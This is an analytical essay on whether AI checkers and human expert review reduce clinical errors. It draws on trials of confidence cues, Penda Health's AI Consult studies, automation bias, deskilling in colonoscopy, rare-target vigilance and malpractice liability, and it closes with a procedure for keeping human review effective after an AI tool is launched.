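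The researchers used programs rather than patient cases and wrote the false notes themselves, but the arrangement they tested is common. A medication checker that receives the line "allergy screen: no conflicts" could stop checking for the same reason, even though the screen may have run before anyone entered the patient's penicillin allergy. The checker's developers should have it verify that line against the current allergy list, in a separate step, before using it to clear a prescription.

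## Whether warnings from an AI checker reduce error

A flag prevents an error only if the user acts on it and then gets the answer right. How often users do both may depend on whose work the checker reviewed, and people use the word "checker" for two different arrangements.

In one case, a doctor asks a chatbot about the man with chest pain, the chatbot answers "heart attack", and the checker warns her that this answer looks doubtful. In the other, the doctor types "heart attack" into the patient's record herself, without using a chatbot, and the checker reads the record and warns her that pain running through to the back could mean a torn aorta.

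The absence of a flag also affects a doctor differently depending on whose work the checker reviews. If it reviews a chatbot's answer, she may take the absence of a flag as a sign that the chatbot is right and accept a diagnosis she never worked out herself. If it reviews her own diagnosis, she has already done that work, though she may have done it less carefully if she expected the checker to catch her mistakes. A trial of one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about the other.

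### Warnings about the AI's answer

The most direct test of warnings about a chatbot's answers is the second trial by Qazi and colleagues. Seventy-two physicians with training in language models worked through six vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations either alone or with two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks. The other used a percentage and a coloured light to show three language models' confidence in that particular recommendation.

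Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) on a rubric that covered their reasoning, final diagnosis and next steps. This suggests that checkers can help, although the benefit could be anywhere from very small to large. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the team's earlier trial, found that planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores by a similar amount this time, the cues recovered about half of the loss.

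The trial's registration sets out the planned rule for the lights. Qazi and colleagues would ask Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 how confident each was in a recommendation, then average the three figures:

- **Red:** the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- **Orange:** the average is above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models are 100% confident. The usual warnings about AI stay on the screen even then.

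Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Three ratings of 95% make it orange. A single rating of 99% rules out green, so few answers can have received a green light. Many good answers probably received an orange light instead, which may have made physicians doubt them.

The 7.6-point gain appears to be an average over all six vignettes, so it doesn't show how the cues affected scores when the advice was right. If they had no effect in that case, physicians must have gained 15.2 points on the three vignettes with wrong advice. If the cues lowered scores by 4 points when the advice was right, the gain when it was wrong must have been 19.2 points. A hospital whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time would get an average gain of about 0.8 points in the first case and an average loss of about 2.8 points in the second, so a buyer needs separate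 scores for right and wrong advice.

Planted errors are probably also easier for a checker to find than real ones. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three judges, but researchers had written the mistakes it judged, so it was not especially likely to accept them. Mistakes a chatbot makes on its own can be harder to catch because other models often make them too. All three judges might have assigned high confidence to "heart attack" for the man with the torn aorta.

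The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy reminder. Only the light could help physicians choose which answers to doubt, and a third group given only the reminder would have shown how much the light added.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* gives some reason for caution from outside medicine. Its participants managed uncrewed vehicles with advice from an automated aid, and showing them how confident the aid was did not improve their accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Some earlier experiments with graded alarms had found a benefit, but their participants had another task to do at the same time. The paper suggests that people may depend more on confidence information when they have less time to check advice. If so, warnings might help on a busy ward, but time pressure doesn't explain why Qazi's physicians benefited, since the study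 plan gave them about 75 minutes for six cases. Perhaps it helped that two of the three judges were not the model that gave the advice.

### Highlights and written criticism

A light applies to a whole answer, whereas a highlight marks the doubtful words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlight on AI-written code with 30 programmers. Marking the words the model had given the lowest probability was no better than marking nothing. Marking the words that programmers were most likely to change, according to a separate prediction, helped them work faster and make more targeted edits. So highlights can help, but sellers should explain how their software chooses what to highlight.

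A checker can also write out its objection. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that such critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also described bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

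In that arrangement, the person mainly filtered out false flags, which is a useful job for an expert. False flags are easier to identify in code than in medicine, because a programmer can run the code to see whether a bug is real, while a doctor warned of a possible aortic dissection has to order a scan.

### When silence looks like approval

Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's outputs are wrong and that a doctor without a checker catches 60% of them, missing 20. With a checker, she examines flagged outputs closely and catches 90% of the errors among them, but she takes the lack of a flag as approval and catches only 30% of the errors the checker misses.

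| | Wrong outputs flagged | Flagged errors she misses | Unflagged errors she misses | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Checker that finds 80% | 40 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Checker that finds 40% | 20 | 2 | 21 | 23 |

The better checker nearly halves the number of errors the expert misses. With the worse one, she misses more errors than she would alone, even though each of its 20 correct flags makes her more careful.

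Let s be the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, c the catch rate without a checker, c₁ the catch rate on flagged errors and c₀ the catch rate on unflagged ones. The checker reduces the number of missed errors only if

**s > (c − c₀) ÷ (c₁ − c₀)**

Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, so the checker has to find more than half of the errors.

These catch rates are invented, but falls of this size do occur. When the aid in Skitka's experiment gave no alert, participants caught about 59% of events, compared with 97% for people who had no aid. Even if participants had caught every event the aid flagged, it would have had to flag about 93% of events for them to do better than people without it. The NHS mammogram readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI had not marked. If they caught 90% of marked cancers, the AI would have to mark about 63% of all cancers before it improved their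 overall sensitivity. Neither system was a language model checking another model's prose, and equivalent figures for such checkers would be useful.

A checker can also help when it raises no warning, because the doctor may then be less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose the chatbot gives 950 right answers alongside the 50 wrong ones, and without a checker she wrongly changes 5% of the right answers, or about 48. With a checker that flags 10% of right answers, say she wrongly changes 15% of the flagged ones and 3% of the rest, or about 40 in total. Counting these mistakes, even the worse checker reduces her total errors from about 68 to 63. A hospital might still reject it, because the 23 chatbot errors she misses could include a torn aorta, while many of the right answers she changes would lead only to an unnecessary test.

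A green rating may persuade users more than the absence of a warning, and users don't always know what the rating refers to. AskTrip, a service that answers clinical questions from published research, rates its "Answer Confidence" by colour. In September 2026, Trip Database (2026), which runs the service, asked users whether a green rating could look like an endorsement of the treatment, after a clinician had read it that way. A green rating can also mean high confidence that a drug doesn't work. The company was considering a new label, "Confidence in this evidence summary". A librarian replied that the confusion was unsurprising because the company advertised its answers as trustworthy.

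A reassuring signal can also make people more confident without any further checking. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with an AI's output on the screen. They sometimes changed their classification because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

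An employer can measure how missing warnings affect users by planting errors that the checker is known to miss. It then compares how often users catch those errors with the checker on and with no checker. A test that includes only errors the checker flags can't detect harm from missing warnings.

### Warnings about the clinician's own decision

The largest studies of a checker that reviews people's own decisions come from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice and treat patients without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinics' checker, AI Consult.

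When a clinical officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. It also sends a summary of local guidelines and examples of problems that deserve each colour. The answer comes back in under three seconds on average, in one of these forms:

- **Green:** a tick, which means that the checker has no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell, which means a moderate concern. The officer can open the comment or ignore it.
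- **Red:** a pop-up about a serious concern. The officer must acknowledge it before going on, but doesn't have to change anything.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who recorded bacterial tonsillitis for a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The officer kept the bacterial diagnosis although the patient's streptococcus test was negative. That may have been right, since other bacteria also cause tonsillitis, but the comment shown dealt only with the anaemia. Resolving every issue a checker raises therefore does not ensure that the whole diagnosis has been examined.

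An earlier version gave advice only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The new version runs during every visit, so an officer who is confident but wrong gets a warning she would not have thought to ask for.

### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it, though that total looks like an error, because the paper's counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which visits had used the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 records.

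In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The paper reports that this averted one diagnostic error every 18.1 visits and one treatment error every 13.9. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The reductions are worthwhile, but the clinicians still made many errors by the raters' standard.

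Physician review was a demanding and noisy standard. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error (a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). The raters also saw only records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the notes of clinicians using it were about a fifth longer than the other group's, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. This makes the 32% fall in history-taking errors, the largest fall for any kind of error, especially hard to interpret.

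The study tested the software together with efforts to get clinicians to act on its alerts. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as the other group, whose alerts were generated but not shown. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, having respected colleagues promote the tool, and telling each clinician how she ranked against her peers in resolving alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The published gains come from this later period. A hospital that buys the software without doing this work would probably get results closer to those of the first month.

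OpenAI makes the model, paid for the study and employs seven of the paper's 18 authors. It also chose the physicians who rated the records. The raters did not know which group a record came from, which limits the scope for bias, but an independent trial was clearly the next step.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which took place at 16 Penda clinics with funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned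 emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the checker (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the result favoured the checker instead, with an odds ratio for failure of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which represents no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit.

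Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the distribution of patients suggests a likely cause. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and officers with and without the checker saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 patients had an officer with the checker and 401 did not. At Pipeline, 90 did and 585 did not. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a raw comparison of the two groups partly reflects differences between clinics.

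Two invented clinics show how this can turn a result around:

| | Failures with the checker | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The checker cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients seen with the checker were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed to it.

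The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is easy to overstate. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the checker, though these are not independent results, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not make clear that the group with the checker had eight more failures.

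The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic, because the tool had reduced diagnosis and treatment errors in the records by about a sixth at most. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

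Physicians found treatment errors in around half of the visits in the earlier study, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most primary care patients evidently get better within two weeks despite an imperfect prescription. The trial's expert panel also rated diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when officers had the checker. Better records are a real gain if they reflect better decisions, but they are a poor measure of patients' short-term health.

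### Sound advice that officers did not follow

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel then judged whether each officer's response to the advice had been justified. The counts in the paper fit together in only one way:

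| Officer's response | Cases | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

When officers departed from the advice, the panel judged them wrong 87% of the time. The main problem here was under-reliance, whereas the physicians who accepted planted errors had relied on AI too much. Clinicians may find it easier to accept a machine's diagnosis before reaching their own than to reverse a decision they have already explained to the patient. Penda found in testing that officers were uncomfortable reversing such decisions, so it moved the alerts earlier in the visit.

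An AI checker can give sound advice even when it is wrong to flag an error. For example, "Check the blood pressure" may be appropriate advice for an officer whose diagnosis is right. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who spoke to NPR, found the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. The ratings in Korom and colleagues' study are consistent with her account. When the last alert about a diagnosis was red, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits. For treatment, the figure was 68%. Alerts about tests did not help identify errors, which were about as common after a red alert (29%) as after a green tick (31%).

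Even among visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, 20.5% contained a diagnostic error, and 33.6% of visits with a green tick for treatment contained a treatment error. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the raters, but some were real. In one safety report, AI Consult did not stop an officer from using a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

Penda had added the tick because, when the checker found no problems and showed nothing, officers waited in case a warning was still coming. The tick saved them the wait, but it also marked about one wrong diagnosis as fine for every four right ones. It is unknown whether the tick made officers less careful. Penda could find out from its existing data, because the software also recorded the ticks it would have shown to clinicians without the tool. If errors are more common where the tick was shown than where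 it was hidden, after allowing for any differences between the visits, the tick is doing harm.

### Alert fatigue

People who see too many warnings stop reading them, which health workers call alert fatigue. At the start of Penda's study, the checker's first response to at least one part of the record was red in about 45% of visits. At that rate, an officer who sees five or six patients an hour, as Njeri says her team may, would have seen a red pop-up in two or three visits an hour.

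A more sensitive checker can lead users to catch fewer errors if its extra false alarms make them ignore more flags. Suppose a checker flags 40 of 50 wrong outputs and 95 correct ones, and users look into 90% of the flags. They examine 36 of the wrong outputs. A more sensitive version flags 48 wrong outputs and 285 correct ones, but if users then look into only 60% of the flags, they examine about 29 of the wrong outputs.

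Penda had several versions of this problem. Early on, the checker gave red alerts when notes lacked details of the patient's history that officers did not usually record, or blood pressure readings for children, which the clinics don't routinely take. A software fault also made each acknowledgement set off another review, so one alert led to the next until engineers changed the triggers to ignore acknowledgements. To reduce needless alerts, Penda rewrote the model's instructions and added examples of what deserved a red alert. Some officers still complained, for instance about red alerts for injections given to patients who were vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

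The consequences can be very serious when a clinician ignores or does not see an alert. During the first month, AI Consult produced several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen, recommending that the clinician reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen. The infant died. Pop-ups did not appear reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these alerts.

False alerts can also do harm when people follow them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infections, cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall. Training people to respond to every alert can therefore introduce errors. Penda ranks officers by unresolved red alerts, which could encourage them to respond to every one. An officer can improve her rank by accepting bad advice, or by wording the record so that the model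 no longer gives a red alert.

One alternative is to change what the screen offers without interrupting anyone. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found that 19 of 24 such changes in hospitals improved care, and 13 of 14 once the reviewers left out studies with a high risk of bias. The most common method was to change the default option. A default works well when the hospital knows the best choice in advance, such as a standard dose, but it can't help a doctor judge whether a patient's chest pain is a heart attack. A quiet warning, such as AI Consult's yellow bell, is better suited to that. A yellow alert about a baby's heart rate led Njeri to listen to his chest, where she heard a sign of the heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. Because yellow alerts don't interrupt, though, an officer in a hurry might have left this one unopened.

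### Whether a clinical officer and a checker make an expert

Clinical officers have the training and licence to treat patients without AI, so they are expert users of a product for primary care. It is harder to say whether an officer and a checker together could count as an expert user for work that would otherwise need a doctor.

Let e be the officer's error rate without help, s the share of her errors that the checker flags and g the share of those that she then corrects. Let t be the share of her right decisions that it flags and b the share of those that she then makes wrong. With the checker,

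**final error rate = e(1 − sg) + (1 − e)tb**

If false flags do no damage, the last term is zero and errors fall by the fraction sg. At Penda, diagnostic errors fell by 16%, which is about what would happen if the checker flagged half of the errors (s) and officers corrected a third of those (g). If officers had corrected 80% of the flagged errors instead, diagnostic errors would have fallen by 40%, from about 35% of visits to 21%. These values of s and g are guesses, but the panel's review of red alerts suggests that better responses to alerts could prevent many more errors, even with the same model.

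Neither study included doctors treating comparable patients, so there is no evidence that the combination matches a doctor. It would be rash to assume that it does when 29% of visits still had diagnostic errors, although doctors rated by the same strict panel might not have done very well either.

The right comparison depends on who would otherwise see the patient. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the richer countries of the OECD. At a Nairobi clinic, the realistic alternative to an officer with AI Consult is usually the same officer without a checker, and in that case AI Consult seems worth its four cents per patient. A hospital that wants to replace doctors with less qualified staff and a checker needs to compare the doctors with their replacements on the same cases, including cases in which the checker gives no warning of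 a serious mistake.

The officers at Penda were also not using AI Consult to check a chatbot. If a provider let them consult a chatbot for diagnoses and ran both tools on GPT-4o, the checker would probably approve many of the chatbot's mistakes, so the gains measured at Penda might not carry over.

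## Keeping review effective over time

A doctor who catches most of the planted errors in a test when an AI tool is introduced may catch far fewer two years later. She may have lost some of the skill she needs to recognise a wrong answer, stopped looking closely because the answers are nearly always right, or learned that disagreeing with the AI is risky for her. The remedy depends on the cause, so her employer has to be able to identify it.

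### Loss of skill

When doctors reject wrong advice, it is mostly because they have a better answer of their own. A doctor whose unaided accuracy declines will therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors, even if she trusts it no more than before.

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did with the software switched off. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence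 interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be chance, and a significant drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

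A supplementary result gives another reason for doubt. With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had the software. Either their skills had declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, or changes in the patients or workload had lowered detection with or without the software.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

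Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish drop may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, it looks more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Also, the count only included growths of at least 5 mm, so it can't show whether doctors began to overlook smaller ones.

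Neither study involved generative AI, and the experiments with generative AI mostly test people who are learning something new. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. In another trial, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help averaged about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

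Other trials found a gain. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that medical students in China who spent a week reviewing orthopaedics with ChatGPT scored moderately higher (0.40 standard deviations) on an unassisted exam than students who used ordinary internet resources. The results probably differ partly because of how people use the AI. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version of the high-school tutor with built-in learning supports largely avoided the harm.

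For a hospital, the more worrying case is the trainee who has used a chatbot since her first week and never learns to work through a diagnosis unaided. *When AI performs, what remains?* calls this never-skilling. It is harder to notice than the loss of a skill, which, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out, shows up when someone does worse on an assessment she used to pass. The trainee has no earlier result for comparison, and her assisted work may look excellent. The hospital can detect the problem only by testing her without the AI and comparing her result with a fixed standard or with the results of trainees from before it had AI.

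### Rare errors and attention

People miss more of the things they are looking for when those things rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

There seem to be two reasons. People learn how long it usually takes to find a target, and after many fruitless searches they give up sooner. They also come to need stronger evidence before they report a target. In simple laboratory displays, letting people correct their answers removed most of the effect, which shows that some of the misses were hasty key presses. With X-ray images of baggage, the effect persisted for some kinds of target even when people could correct themselves.

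Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

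These results transfer only partly to a doctor reading a chatbot's answer. A baggage screener looks for a shape, while the doctor has to notice that an argument is wrong or a diagnosis is missing, and she may know things about the patient that make her suspicious. But after a hundred good answers, she can still stop checking sooner and need more evidence before she doubts the next one. Trials with clinicians and chatbots have used far higher error rates than a good product should have, so they can't show how large this effect is. Some evidence comes from detection software. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

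A better AI can still benefit patients even if users catch a smaller share of its errors. In the first experiment, volunteers missed about 35 tools per 1,000 displays when tools were common and 3 when they were rare. The benefit disappears only if the share of errors that users miss grows by as large a factor as the number of errors shrinks.

The danger is that errors become more common again after users have become less alert. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and its users now catch 40% of its errors instead of 60%. They miss 6 errors in 1,000 cases. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, they miss 30 in 1,000 until they become more careful, whereas alert users would have missed 20.

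A decline in attention should show up as a difference between test results. The doctor still does well without the AI and catches planted errors when she knows she is being tested, but she misses them during routine work when she doesn't know.

### What the law rewards

Doctors also have to consider the consequences of wrongly overruling the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors. They read about a patient with signs of a stroke. An AI had flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleed worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

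AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes how jurors responded to two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already on it, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it alone first and again after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, even though the radiologist had missed the bleed twice. From those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

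*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November 2026 that 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist had overruled an AI that correctly found a brain bleed, and 78.7% did in a similar case about lung cancer. These results come from an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 people, published in June 2025 and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and half did when the AI had missed the bleed too.

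So a radiologist who misses a bleed is in a much weaker legal position if the AI found it. Suppose she doubts 20 of the AI's flags and one of them is real. If she overrules all 20, she misses one bleed and may well lose in court. If she accepts all 20, then 19 patients have further tests they didn't need, but patients seldom sue over that. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high."

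Radiologists who agree with a wrong AI still run some legal risk, though less than those who overrule a correct one. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half the jurors found against the radiologist. That share fell to a third when jurors were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Lawyers are in a different position, because courts sanction them for accepting a chatbot's invented citations.

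*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association now wants the law to protect physicians from liability if they used an AI product as intended and it injured a patient. Under the association's policy, a hospital that requires its staff to use a product should be responsible for the harm it causes. That seems fair to a doctor who had no choice. But protecting physicians from liability would also remove one of the few penalties for accepting a wrong answer, unless using a product "as intended" includes checking its answers.

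The jurors answered online and did not deliberate, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. Neither experiment measured whether radiologists change their decisions because of the legal risk. A hospital can look for signs of this in its own records if doctors write down an answer before they see the AI's. Doctors under legal pressure would often switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and they would order more follow-up tests after false flags.

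### Upkeep after launch

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." Most of the following procedure is not established either, although some steps have better support than others.

1. Plant errors in routine work. Airports already do something similar, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. With a chatbot, the software has to reveal the planted error as soon as the doctor records her decision, before any order takes effect. If 30 doctors each see one planted error a month, three months' results are enough to estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within about 10 percentage points. The mammogram study shows that hospitals can measure misses this way. Feedback may also restore vigilance: in laboratory searches of baggage images, short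 bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer rare ones later. Nobody seems to have tested either use with a chatbot in a working clinic.

2. Track overrides together with later outcomes. A falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. To tell which, the hospital takes a random sample of cases, including ones where the doctor accepted the AI's answer, and compares that answer with the diagnosis the patient eventually received. This gives the AI's error rate p. Since a doctor can't catch an error without departing from the AI's answer,

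   **catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ p**

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors override it in 1%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. This comparison can be justified without a trial, but it depends on outcomes that may not be known for months.

3. Schedule work without the AI, and score it separately. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, propose both. The Polish centres were already switching the software off on randomly chosen days, and detection without it fell anyway, so if the fall was real, alternating days was not enough to prevent it. Separate scores would at least reveal a decline. Simulated or closed cases are a good choice for this practice, because no patient then goes without help that the AI could have given. Trainees need more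 of it than anyone else, before they get the AI as well as after.

4. Limit how many outputs one person reviews in an hour. In Poland, the fall in detection coincided with a much heavier caseload, and pathologists relied slightly more on AI when they had a ten-second countdown. Neither result says where to set the limit. A hospital could start from the time a careful check took in its launch test, and lower the number of cases if doctors are finishing much faster than that and missing planted errors.

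5. Retest after every model update. A new model may make fewer errors but different ones, and its users' habits will still suit the old one. The hospital reruns a fixed set of cases through the model on the day of the update, which takes no doctors' time, and switches the planted errors to ones the new model actually makes. It can do this only if it knows about the update, so the contract should oblige the supplier to give notice. No trial has compared hospitals that retest with hospitals that don't, but a catch rate measured on last year's model is evidence about last year's errors.

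## Whether expert review improves on AI alone

Even if a hospital keeps its reviewers alert, its patients may do worse than if the AI's answers had gone through unreviewed. CORA, the dermatology assistant, clearly helped the physicians who used it. But the physicians' final answers were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for CORA's own answers, so the physicians ended up with 36 more errors than CORA.

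### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (0.07 to 0.39).

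The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People naming birds from photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Adding people to the AI therefore cut the error rate for birds from 27% to 10%, so people corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. For hotel reviews, it raised the error rate from 27% to 31%, so people must have changed at least 4 of every 73 right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest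 that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This seems likely to me, though the experiments they pooled weren't designed to test it.

The kind of task also mattered. Pairing hurt performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (−0.27) and may have helped when it was to produce something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, which could be due to chance). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference.

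All of these experiments were published before July 2023, so few involved anything like a current chatbot. Their results also varied enormously. The comparison is slightly biased against the human-AI pairs, because it measures them against the person or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in each experiment, and some of those scores were higher partly by luck.

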